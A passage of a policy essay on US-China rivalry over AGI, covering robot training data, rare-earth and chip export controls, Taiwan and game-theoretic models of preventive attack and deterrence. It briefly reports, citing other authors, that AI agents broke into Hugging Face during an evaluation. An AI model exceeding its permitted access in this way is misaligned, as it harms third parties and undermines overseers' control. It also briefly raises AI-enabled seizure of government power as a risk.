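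Other experiments found larger differences. *ExoGS* (2026) compared demonstrations that a computer generated from recordings with demonstrations that a person gave by controlling the robot remotely. On a simple pick-and-place task, the robot succeeded 50 per cent of the time after training on the generated data and 72 per cent after training on the real data. But when it had to handle new objects, it succeeded 76 per cent of the time with generated data that included digital versions of those objects, and never with the real data. Simulation made it easy to add variety, though each example was less accurate.

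*InstructMove* (2026) got its best results by combining 2,000 simulated demonstrations with 200 real ones, but the robot still succeeded in only 34 of 50 attempts to reach for an object and 18 of 50 to lift one. Simulators are least reliable for soft materials, liquids, long tasks and delicate contact between objects, according to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026). Factory work often involves all four, from fitting cables to sealing joints. Engineers also need real robots to check that movements that work in simulation are physically possible, as *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) points out.

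We think these results weaken the argument for the physical loop but don't refute it. Data from working robots is probably most valuable at the end of training, when a company is trying to raise reliability from 90 to 99.9 per cent. China would have an advantage at that stage if its factories used many more AI-controlled robots than American factories did.

### Whether robot data could produce better frontier models

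Some Chinese scientists see robots as a path to AGI, but better robot software wouldn't by itself give China the lead in frontier models. The experiments measure whether a robot can pack a phone, and none shows that the data makes a model better at mathematics or AI research.

*Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025) gives a small example of a working robot that could improve a more general model. For two weeks, a robot scanned shelves in a university library and identified the books, using the library's catalogue to label its pictures automatically. Those pictures could teach the model to read worn or partly hidden titles in several languages. This gain is real and took only one robot, but it is a long way from AGI.

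China's industrial lead could help its AI more by easing its chip shortage. Better factory robots and precision machinery might help Chinese companies make chipmaking equipment, and profits from selling robots could pay for data centres. Easing the shortage would take much longer than collecting data, because China would still have to learn to make the optics and light sources for the most advanced lithography machines.

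### Which lead is easier to copy

China could match or steal an American AI model within months. The United States couldn't acquire China's robot supply chain the same way, because even if it copied the design of a motor, it would still need the factory, the machine tools and workers who know how to keep them running.

Precision gears are an example of how long this takes. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's current supply could support about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every suitable gear went into one. They expect gear production to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think it could grow 10 to 30 times if demand suddenly soared. Gears are much easier to make than advanced chips, but Chinese gear makers have the advantage of being near the companies that assemble robots, so they can often test new designs quickly.

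JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) concludes that the United States is ahead overall, but that China is gaining in the areas where a lead is hardest to reverse. This is a reasonable warning against relying on a lead in models, but the same analysis calls hardware the clearest American advantage, and the chips and data centres behind it are also slow to copy. The most durable American lead may therefore be in computing hardware rather than in models.

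AGI could help a country copy an industry faster. It could give inexperienced engineers much of the knowledge that now exists only inside established suppliers, and help them find mistakes before installing equipment. But China could use similar AI to copy ASML's machines or improve Huawei's chips. Unless one country had the AI to itself, better AI would make it easier for each to catch up in the other's field.

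### What each outcome would require

For the United States to win in both fields, AGI would have to speed up American industry before China obtained similar AI. If the number of American robots doubled every six months, the United States would have to keep China's AI behind for more than three years, which would take much better security and probably tighter control of chips. If China remained only eight months behind, the number of American robots would have to double every two months. A very fast intelligence explosion could make that rate possible, but the United States would still have to build the machines. Help from Japan and Germany would make an American victory easier, as would a supply of parts that China didn't control.

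China could win in both fields if its models became good enough that the remaining American advantage hardly mattered. That could happen if AI progress slowed while copying stayed easy, or if China solved its chip shortage. It could also happen if data from real robots turned out to be essential for AGI, though the success of human recordings and simulation as substitutes makes this less likely. In each case, China would also need robots that did useful work at scale, because having many humanoids that only dance wouldn't give it much power.

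Leadership would stay divided if China remained months behind the United States in AI models and short of advanced chips, while the United States remained years behind China in building machines. These conditions mostly hold today, and they could continue after AGI if each new American advance reached China before American factories could make full use of it. We therefore think divided leadership is more likely than a single winner in the first few years after AGI.

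Over a longer period, the division could shift in China's favour. If the United States stayed seven months ahead in models but China kept ten times as many capable robots, China would have nearly the same AI and get far more physical work out of it. The United States would then have to use its lead in chips to make up the difference, for example by running many more copies of its AI or by producing designs that Chinese factories couldn't match.

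## What each country could cut off from the other

If the US led in AI software and China in robots, each country would need supplies from the other. American humanoid robots need magnets that come almost entirely from China, and Chinese AI labs still want chips that American companies design and a Taiwanese company makes. Both governments have tried to use this dependence to pressure each other, most openly in 2025.

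### Who needs what

The strongest magnets contain the rare earths neodymium and praseodymium, often with a little dysprosium and terbium to keep them working when a motor gets hot. These metals are fairly common in the Earth's crust, but separating them and turning them into alloys and finished magnets is hard, and China dominates those stages. Its share of magnet production rose from about half in 2005 to 94 per cent in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's analysis *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. American robot makers also buy Chinese motors and batteries, and chipmakers need gallium and germanium, which China refines.

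| Supply | Who controls it | Approximate share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth magnets | China | 94% in 2024 |
| Refined rare earths | China | 85% in 2025 |
| Lithium-ion batteries | China | More than three quarters |
| The most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nearly all |
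| Chip-design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | About three quarters |

China can cut off supplies to the US by itself because the factories are on Chinese territory. Most of what Chinese AI companies need comes from Taiwan and America's allies, so Washington has to persuade or pressure those suppliers to cut China off. It can do this partly because it claims legal authority over foreign products made with American technology.

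Chinese robot makers are less exposed to a US chip cutoff than Chinese AI labs. The Nvidia chip in some Unitree robots only has to run a small model, so it is much easier to replace than the thousands of chips that train a large one.

### The exchange of 2025

In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened its controls on chip technology, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. When President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world the following April, China responded by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, as well as samarium, which is used in heat-resistant magnets for missiles and aircraft. China also barred 16 American entities from buying dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export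 controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports.

Manufacturers ran short of magnets within weeks. China's magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago car plant for a week. Elon Musk said the controls had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot, and that China wanted assurances the magnets weren't for military use.

Washington could reply with export controls as well as tariffs. In April it stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. The two countries agreed to a truce on 12 May, but later that month Washington restricted chip-design software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. In early July it lifted those restrictions, and China agreed to approve rare-earth exports faster, according to TechSpot's *US lifts chip design software export ban to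 China*. That same month, Nvidia prepared to resume H20 sales in China, according to Caixin's *China, U.S. Race to Deny the Other Economic Leverage* (2025).

The second round was bigger. At the end of September, the Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule extended export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company they owned at least half of. On 9 October, China added five more rare earths to its controls, along with processing equipment and technical information such as design drawings and process specifications (listed in Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls*). It also restricted battery materials and, most ambitiously, claimed the right to require licenses for products made anywhere in the world with Chinese rare earths or Chinese rare-earth technology, much as Washington does with chips. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff the next day.

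Three weeks later, Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to suspend both sets of measures for a year. The United States also halved one of its tariffs, and China promised to end investigations of American chip companies (Lowenkron, 2025, *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms*). According to Hogan Lovells' *Trump-Xi meeting calmed US-China trade tensions with initial agreements*, China agreed only to suspend the October measures and ease some licences. It kept the rest of its licensing system, although the White House called the deal a "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed since 2023.

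China probably gained more from the exchange. It gave up controls it had announced only weeks earlier, while Washington gave up a rule that would have restricted thousands of Chinese companies. But the restrictions that matter most for AGI, those on the best AI chips and on lithography machines, stayed in place.

### Where the controls stand

The year ran out in November 2026, and both governments extended the truce by only two months.

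| Control | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China's licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| China's wider rare-earth and battery controls (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| The US Affiliates Rule (September 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
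| The US rule on renting AI chips abroad (November 2026) | In force |

Suspended controls can return quickly. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) warns exporters that the Commerce Department could reinstate the Affiliates Rule without further notice. Both countries have also kept adding controls during the truce. In August, China tightened exports of drones and their key components in response to American restrictions on Chinese companies, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). Washington's rule on rented chips followed in November, which also requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.

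China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after that rule came out, but a week later it extended the suspension of its gallium ban, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thinks Beijing has good reason to hold back because it wants to preserve its relationship with Trump and stop further American controls.

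### What makes a chokepoint strong

A chokepoint does more damage if the seller has a large market share, the buyer has small stockpiles, and replacing the supply takes a long time. A government is also more likely to cut off supply if that would do little harm to its own country.

A rough formula combines the first three. Suppose a buyer loses a share s of its supply, needs R months to replace it, and has enough in stock for m months of normal use. If output falls in proportion to the shortage, the buyer loses sR − m months of output. A country that loses 90 per cent of its magnets, needs two years to replace them and has three months of stocks would lose 18.6 months of the output that depends on magnets. With a year's stocks, it would lose 9.6 months. With three months of stocks and a replacement time of one year, it would lose 7.8 months.

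### Rare-earth magnets

China has a large share of the magnet market, and a shortage of these cheap parts can stop production of much more expensive products. The IEA estimates that China's October controls on rare earths, fully applied, would put $6.5 trillion a year of output outside China at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion in the United States. The actual loss would be smaller, because the estimate counts the full value of products that need rare earths, and manufacturers would redesign some motors and save magnets for their most valuable products.

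Stockpiles are the obvious remedy. The IEA estimates that holding a year's supply for every country outside China would have a net cost of about $200 million a year. If a full cutoff really cost $6.5 trillion, the stockpile would be worth the money even if the chance of a cutoff were only 1 in 32,500 a year. If the loss were a hundredth as large, it would still be worth the money at 1 in 325. But a country that relies on Chinese licences can't easily build a stockpile, since Beijing decides how much each buyer gets. Stocks of refined metal also don't help much without factories to make them into magnets.

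Replacing Chinese magnets would take years. Projects outside China are expected to produce less than a fifth of the magnets that the rest of the world will need in 2035, and filling the gap across the whole supply chain would take about $60 billion of investment. That is a small sum by the standards of AI companies, but the equipment and know-how are harder to get. For one process that improves magnets' performance, the IEA found only one equipment supplier outside China, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

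The United States could supply its most important users sooner. MP Materials, in which the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake, plans to open a second plant in 2028 that would bring its capacity to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year. If a humanoid needs 3 kilograms of magnets, that would be enough for 3.3 million humanoids a year, slightly more than the annual world output that Denain and Rivière think is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. Carmakers and weapons makers want the same magnets, so robots would get only part of the supply. Still, this suggests that China's control of the magnet supply could slow an American robot industry for a few years but not prevent one.

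A cutoff would cost China little at first, because its magnet exports bring in only a few billion dollars a year, but the cost would grow as customers found other suppliers. Dysprosium and terbium sell in Europe for about five times the Chinese price, which gives producers in other countries a strong reason to expand. Buyers can afford higher prices, since tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1 per cent to the cost of a car. China's share of rare-earth refining has already fallen from over 90 per cent in 2023 to 85 per cent in 2025, and could reach 70 per cent by 2035 if planned projects open on time, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). Buyers can also use less, as Japan did when it cut its rare-earth use by 30 per cent after China restricted exports in 2010.

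### Advanced AI chips

Advanced chips are even harder to replace than magnets. To make a substitute, China needs memory, design software, and either ASML's lithography machines or an alternative. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that could generate the light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took over a decade to go from its first prototypes to machines chipmakers could use in mass production, though China has the advantage of knowing the technology works.

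But chips last for years, so laboratories could keep using the ones they have after a cutoff. The cutoff would mainly slow the growth of China's stock. If the American stock kept growing at its recent pace and China's didn't grow at all, the American stock would go from about five times the size of China's to more than 16 times after one year and 54 times after two. China makes some chips of its own, so the real ratio would rise more slowly.

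Cutting off magnets works much faster, because car factories use them up every day and keep small stocks. China therefore has more leverage in a dispute that lasts a few weeks, which fits the events of October 2025, but the United States has more in a contest over AGI that lasts several years. Washington could also get faster results by stopping the software updates and repairs that Chinese chip factories depend on, although ASML and the Dutch government would have to agree.

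Chip controls cost American companies far more revenue than magnet controls cost Chinese ones. Jefferies estimates that the November rule alone could cost Nvidia tens of billions of dollars next year, but Nvidia can sell many of those chips to other customers as long as demand exceeds supply.

### Taiwan

TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips, most of them in Taiwan, so a war there would hurt American AI companies immediately. Taiwan imports more than 95 per cent of its energy and stores only about 11 days' supply of natural gas, which generates almost half of its electricity. A Chinese blockade alone could therefore shut down chip factories within weeks unless Taiwan found other fuel or severely rationed power.

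American companies would keep the chips they already owned, but their supply of new ones would shrink to what TSMC's Arizona plant and a few competitors could make. China's AI companies would have less to lose directly. TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers in late 2024 under American pressure, and the November 2026 rule makes it harder for chipmakers to accept advanced designs from companies without American approval, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies would still lose the Nvidia chips they buy or rent and the Taiwanese chips in their phones and computers.

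American chip controls may have made Taiwan's factories less of a deterrent to a Chinese blockade. When both countries relied on TSMC for AI chips, both had a reason to keep it running. China now gets little from TSMC, so a Chinese leader who feared an American AGI might see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to slow the US down.

A blockade of Taiwan would be a poor way for China to take the lead, though. At the end of 2025, the United States had about 10 million more H100 equivalents than China. If Taiwan stopped exporting, American companies added nothing and Chinese factories added a million H100 equivalents a year, China would need ten years to catch up. It would need longer now, because the American stock has grown. A blockade looks more attractive if China only wants to prevent the US from pulling further ahead.

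China also couldn't expect to capture Taiwan's chip factories and use them, because they need foreign chemicals, spare parts and engineers, and ASML can reportedly disable its machines remotely. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would reduce China's output by almost 17 per cent in the first year and America's by almost 7 per cent. We think these losses deter China in ordinary times. They would deter it much less if its leaders believed that American AI was about to become strong enough to threaten their rule.

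### Restraint or a reason to hurry

Wang, a research fellow at a Beijing think tank, says in Domino Theory's *Why the Latest U.S.-China Trade Agreement Might Hold for Now* that China's use of rare earths has balanced America's use of chips and created "a form of mutual deterrence". The October 2025 deal supports him, since each side dropped its newest controls once it saw what the other could do. So does Beijing's mild response in November 2026. But China's leverage didn't stop Washington from issuing the rule on rented chips. This kind of deterrence may prevent the most extreme measures but still allow a steady series of smaller ones.

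Trade restrictions also differ from nuclear weapons in that each use weakens the next. A threat to cut off magnets encourages the other country to build magnet factories, while a nuclear threat doesn't make cities any easier to defend. After the 2025 truce, The Wire China described both countries as rushing to loosen the hold each has over the other.

A cutoff is most dangerous when the target country can't replace the supply in time. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off oil to Japan, which bought most of its oil from America and had enough in stock for about two years. Japan's leaders had to give up their war in China or seize oil fields in south-east Asia before the stocks ran out, and in December they attacked. A cutoff of chips wouldn't stop China's army or economy in the same way, so the pressure on Beijing would be weaker. The pressure would be closer to what Japan faced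 if China's leaders thought that falling behind in AI would eventually end their country's independence.

### Pax Silica and China's chip programme

Pax Silica, a coalition the State Department launched in December 2025, is the main American attempt to build an AI supply chain that doesn't depend on rivals, from minerals through chips to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. Taiwan took part in the first meeting without signing. In November 2026 Trump also promoted mineral deals with India, Japan and Australia to reduce reliance on "any single foreign supplier", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

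The coalition's members have most of the skills it needs. Japan makes magnets, Australia mines rare earths and South Korea makes memory. But refineries outside China cost about 50 per cent more to run, and the declaration doesn't bind anyone to buy the more expensive product. China can also punish members for cooperating with Washington by restricting exports to one of them at a time. It tightened controls on exports of dual-use goods to Japan in January 2026. South Korea has a particular reason to be careful because its companies have large chip factories in China.

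China has no comparable group of allies with advanced chip industries, so it is trying to build the whole chip supply chain at home. In 2024 it set up a state semiconductor fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. China's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips also protect Huawei from competition. The memory maker CXMT is aiming for 30 per cent of the world market for DRAM, the most common computer memory, by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. High-bandwidth memory is a form of DRAM that is harder to make, so success there would also help Chinese AI chips.

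### If one side escapes first

The United States will probably end its most urgent dependence before China ends its own. Around 2030, it could have enough magnets for its weapons and for a growing number of robots, even if its carmakers still relied on China. China is unlikely to be making the most advanced chips in large numbers by then.

Washington could then tighten its chip controls with less fear of Chinese retaliation. China would still have batteries, motors and gallium to withhold, so its leverage would shrink gradually. But Chinese leaders can see the American factories being built, and they may decide to use their control of magnets while it still works. They could demand better access to chips in 2027, for example, and stop exporting magnets if Washington refused. Such a crisis would be more dangerous than the one in 2025, because neither side could assume that waiting would improve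 its position.

If China became self-sufficient in chips first, the United States would lose its most durable advantage in AI and would still need Chinese magnets. American officials who expected this would have a similar reason to apply the chip controls as strictly as possible beforehand, which may partly explain November's rule.

Self-sufficiency could also make the two countries less afraid of each other. The United States would have less to lose from a Chinese blockade of Taiwan if it made its own magnets and chips, and China would have less reason to fear an embargo if it made its own chips. This would be mostly bad for Taiwan, because both countries would have less economic reason to keep it out of a war. For the two powers, the transition is probably the most dangerous period, and it would be safer if they became self-sufficient at about the same speed.

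## How the belief in a single winner could lead to war

AGI may never let one country dominate the other, but governments act on what they expect. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, the strategist Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. If China's leaders thought an American lab was a year away from a system that would leave China permanently subordinate, they would have a reason to act within that year, even if the system later proved disappointing.

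Some prominent Americans have encouraged this belief. Leopold Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that the military balance could survive if the United States fell behind in one or two technologies, such as stealth, but that the United States "must win" the race to superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites Dario Amodei's hope that military superiority would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Officials in Beijing could easily read that as a plan to end Communist rule in China.

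Qian thinks Washington's own fears come less from benchmarks, on which Chinese models are consistently behind, than from stories about China's other advantages. She thinks the people who tell these stories often mistake China's ambitions for achievements.

Neither government seems to expect a sudden defeat yet. In an essay on avoiding war during the transition to superintelligence, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr reviews the evidence and finds that American officials assume the US is ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). The danger is that these expectations could change quickly if one country announced a breakthrough.

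### Why a promise of restraint might not help

The United States could promise not to use superintelligence against China, but China would have no way to hold it to the promise.

Suppose the two countries are dividing something worth 100. In a war today, each side would win half on average but lose 20 in the fighting, leaving each with 30. Both would prefer to war a permanent deal that gave the United States 60 and China 40. But if the United States got superintelligence, it could cut China's share to 10, and China could no longer resist. China's leaders can foresee this, so they would choose 30 from a war now over 10 later.

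Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Neither side in the example has misjudged the other, so better intelligence wouldn't prevent the war.

Nuclear weapons change the result by making war more destructive. If each side lost 45 in a war, fighting would leave China with only 5, so it would accept 10. Leaders have also held back when the target had no nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test and raised the idea of joint action with the Soviet Union, but President Johnson decided against it. In 1914, however, German generals feared that rearmament would make Russia too strong to beat by about 1917, and many historians think this made them more willing to fight.

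A leading country can make a promise more believable by giving up some of its power in advance, for example by accepting inspectors or by not building a missile defence that could stop China's retaliation. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself help countries make binding commitments, but that help might come too late, because the rival has to decide whether to attack before the AGI is finished.

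### When a preventive attack would pay

A preventive attack is worthwhile for a state if s × q × L > C. Here q is the chance that the rival will otherwise win decisively, L is the state's loss if the rival wins, s is the chance that the attack prevents that win, and C is the state's expected loss from attacking.

Suppose L is 100, q is 30 per cent and s is 50 per cent. The expected benefit of the attack is then 15. If the attack carries a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war, and the government values that loss at 500, the expected loss is 25, so attacking makes the government worse off. But if q rises above 50 per cent and nothing else changes, the benefit exceeds the loss. A government could therefore go from tolerating a rival's AI programme to bombing it because one alarming intelligence report raised its estimate of q.

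The risk of nuclear war matters just as much. With q at 30 per cent, the attack would seem worthwhile if leaders thought that risk was below 3 per cent. Katzke and Futerman think a government might persuade itself that it could keep the war small by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first wouldn't rule out either kind of attack.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why a government might not attack. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over AI work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

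A government that could attack later would often do better to wait. If it put the chance of the rival winning, q, at 60 per cent, attacking now would bring an expected benefit of 30 and a loss of 25, for a net gain of 5. If it could wait until it knew whether the rival was going to win, and an attack would still have a 50 per cent chance of working, waiting would be worth 0.6 × (50 − 25), or 15. But if the rival's defences were about to cut that chance to 25 per cent, waiting would be worth nothing. The government would then attack now, even though its fear of the rival's AI had not grown.

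### Philip Root's games

The United States and China also each have to consider what the other will do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models this as a series of games.

His first game is a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does. Mutual sabotage is therefore the equilibrium, meaning that neither country can gain by changing only its own choice.

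Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of striking first. Each addition makes the countries more competitive and the situation less stable. In the last version, he adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) and the spread of dangerous AI to others. These shared risks can create the conditions for cooperation to prevent that spread.

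A simple example, with made-up numbers rather than Root's, shows how shared risks can have this effect. Each country either cooperates or competes, and the table gives the payoff to the United States. China's payoffs are the mirror image.

| What the countries do | No shared risk | Shared loss of 5 if anyone competes | Shared loss of 5 for each country that competes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
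| Only the US competes | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Only China competes | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Both compete | 1 | −4 | −9 |

With no shared risk, the United States does better by competing, whatever China does. In the middle column, it should cooperate if China cooperates and compete if China competes. In the last column, it should cooperate even if China doesn't, because a second competitor adds as much danger as the first. Cooperation therefore requires both governments to believe that AI could be catastrophic and that their own restraint would reduce the danger. A government that expects its rival to build the dangerous system anyway may see little point in holding back.

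Repetition usually makes cooperation easier, because a country that cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow, but in Root's analysis it makes matters worse. With the payoffs in the first column, if both countries would stop cooperating for good after either cheated, cooperation is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is at least a third. If a wonder weapon raised the payoff for competing alone from 4 to 10, that chance would have to be at least 78 per cent. A weapon that settled the contest would also leave the rival unable to punish the cheating.

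### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman begin by accepting the assumptions behind the race: that superintelligence will give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand what is at stake and care most about survival. But if all this is true, a rival will see the project as a threat to its existence and try to stop it.

They think a country could race without a serious risk of war in only three cases. The rival might not understand the importance of superintelligence, but this would contradict the assumption that governments are well informed. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the size of the data centres. Or the rival might believe it could still win, but then the race must be close enough that the leader could lose.

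The last case is closest to the present situation, because China is only six to eight months behind. Amodei wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" so that American companies have time for safety work. But a larger lead would give China less hope of catching up, and so more reason to interfere. The United States could use the extra time more safely if it first convinced China that it wasn't seeking permanent superiority.

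Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. This matches the table's middle column. With those payoffs, the United States should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that China will. If the loss from cooperating alone were 25 instead of 5, the United States would need to be 84 per cent sure that China would cooperate. A promise might be enough in the first case, but the second would require good inspections.

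They expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and have little connection to the rest of the economy. This is the weakest part of their case, because civilian AI uses the same chips and data centres, as Stokes warns in his CNAS report. A data centre that trained a dangerous model could be serving ordinary customers a month later.

"Self-defeating" is also too strong. In the earlier example, China believed there was a 30 per cent chance of a decisive American victory and still did better by not attacking. A country might therefore get through the race without a war, but it would still have to keep control of its AI and stop whoever ran it from taking over the government. Katzke and Futerman think an AI powerful enough to dominate China would probably destroy American democracy too, because the people who controlled it would no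 longer need anyone's consent.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose to keep the peace by making a bid for AI dominance pointless. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each country threatens to sabotage any project that might give its rival a monopoly on superintelligence. The sabotage could range from secretly corrupting a training run to bombing data centres. If the threat works, no country tries to seize a monopoly, so no attack is needed.

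*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates two claims about MAIM. The first is that MAIM already describes the world, so rivals would stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. The second is that governments should try to maintain such a balance, with both countries improving their AI slowly and safely under the threat of sabotage. Someone could accept the first claim and still think the second is bad advice.

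Mazarr rejects the proposal partly because he doesn't think the threat is credible. American and Chinese AI depends on hundreds of potential targets, and he argues that neither country could hit so many in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks would be easier, but Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether these would be enough. Even successful sabotage might only cause a delay. If each operation set an American laboratory back three months, China would need two or three operations to catch up, and the target would be more careful each time.

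The threatened country would also struggle to know when to act. Suppose that in a given quarter there is a 2 per cent chance that the rival is about to win, and that the threatened country's intelligence service raises the alarm 90 per cent of the time when this is true and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. Only about 16 per cent of alarms would be correct. With s at 50 per cent and L at 100, an attack after an alarm would be worth about 8, much less than the cost of 25. A cautious government would probably ignore the alarm, and a frightened one would probably attack a rival that wasn't about to win.

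A clear red line would help, but Mazarr expects superintelligence to come from many small steps and to be much stronger in some fields than in others, so no single step would obviously justify a war. If he is right, MAIM is harder to use but also less necessary, because the rival would have time to respond in other ways. But small steps can follow each other very quickly in an intelligence explosion, so his argument depends heavily on how long a country needs to turn better AI into weapons and industrial output.

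Mazarr's strongest objection is to the comparison with nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, peace depended on each country's ability to retaliate after an attack, so neither had to rush. Under MAIM, each has to be ready to strike first, before the other's AI can prevent it. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which both sides constantly look for signs that they are too late.

Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so agreeing on limits would be safer. That is reasonable for cyberattacks on training runs. But Mueller points out that a government may be unable to prove who was behind a cyberattack or an assassination, and then it can't reliably deter such attacks by threatening retaliation. It might also blame the wrong country. Rendall and colleagues argue that AIs already knowingly break rules,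 citing a case in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. If such agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might not believe they had acted without orders.

### When the danger would be greatest

CNAS divides the arrival of AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. The table shows how the case for a preventive attack might change between phases, using illustrative probabilities and a loss of 100.

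| Phase | Chance that the rival otherwise wins decisively | Chance that an attack prevents it | Value of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are pursuing AGI | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| One is about to get it | 60% | 50% | 30 |
| Only one has it | 70% | 20% | 14 |
| Both have it | 10% | 20% | 2 |

If an attack costs 25, it is worthwhile only in the second phase. Before that phase, the threat is too uncertain to justify attacking. After it, the leader can use its AGI to defend itself or restart the system elsewhere.

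The third phase could be worse if AGI took a long time to produce military power. The leader would still have to build its weapons and factories, so an attack might have a 50 per cent chance of preventing its victory, which would make the attack worth 35. But a rival that expected to have its own AGI within eight months would have less to fear. The danger is therefore probably greatest in the months just before and after one country gets AGI.

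Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe it. Both countries might then think, at the same time, that the other was in the second phase. He advises Washington to track the inputs to AGI and to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from getting it. This is milder than the call to prepare for military strikes described in Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, though Stokes does discuss bombing data centres, an option he says "would be the most dangerous".

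According to Il Quotidiano del Sud, he also considers diplomacy, faster American development, espionage and cyberattacks, and a government would probably try these first. Suppose a cyberattack has a 20 per cent chance of success and a 1 per cent risk of leading to nuclear war. If q is 30 per cent, its expected benefit is 6 and its expected harm is 5, so it is worthwhile even though the open attack wasn't. But ten such operations would carry a combined risk of almost 10 per cent, about twice that of the open attack, so the two countries could end up at war without either deciding that a war was worth it.

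### Making an attack less useful

A government could make an attack less useful for both sides instead of threatening its rival. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to focus on getting through the transition to AGI without a disaster, whatever course it takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons.

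Resilience would give both countries less reason to attack. If American data centres could survive an attack, China would have a smaller chance of stopping an American project, which would lower s. If American defences could cope with Chinese AI weapons, the United States would lose less by coming second, which would lower L. In the example where q was 60 per cent, an attack brought a gain of 30 and a loss of 25. Halving either s or L would reduce the gain to 15, less than the loss.

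Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, also relies mainly on resilience. He would add better intelligence, enough investment to keep up in AI, and formal promises by the US and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. A promise backed by well-protected data centres is more useful, because the country relying on it has less to lose if the other breaks it.

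Protecting data centres takes time and can look threatening. If China saw the United States dispersing and hiding its data centres, it might conclude that it had to attack before the work was finished. Hidden data centres would also be harder to inspect. Measures that leave the sites visible, such as better cybersecurity and backup power, avoid much of this problem and would be the safest to start with.

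### Whether a faster race would be safer

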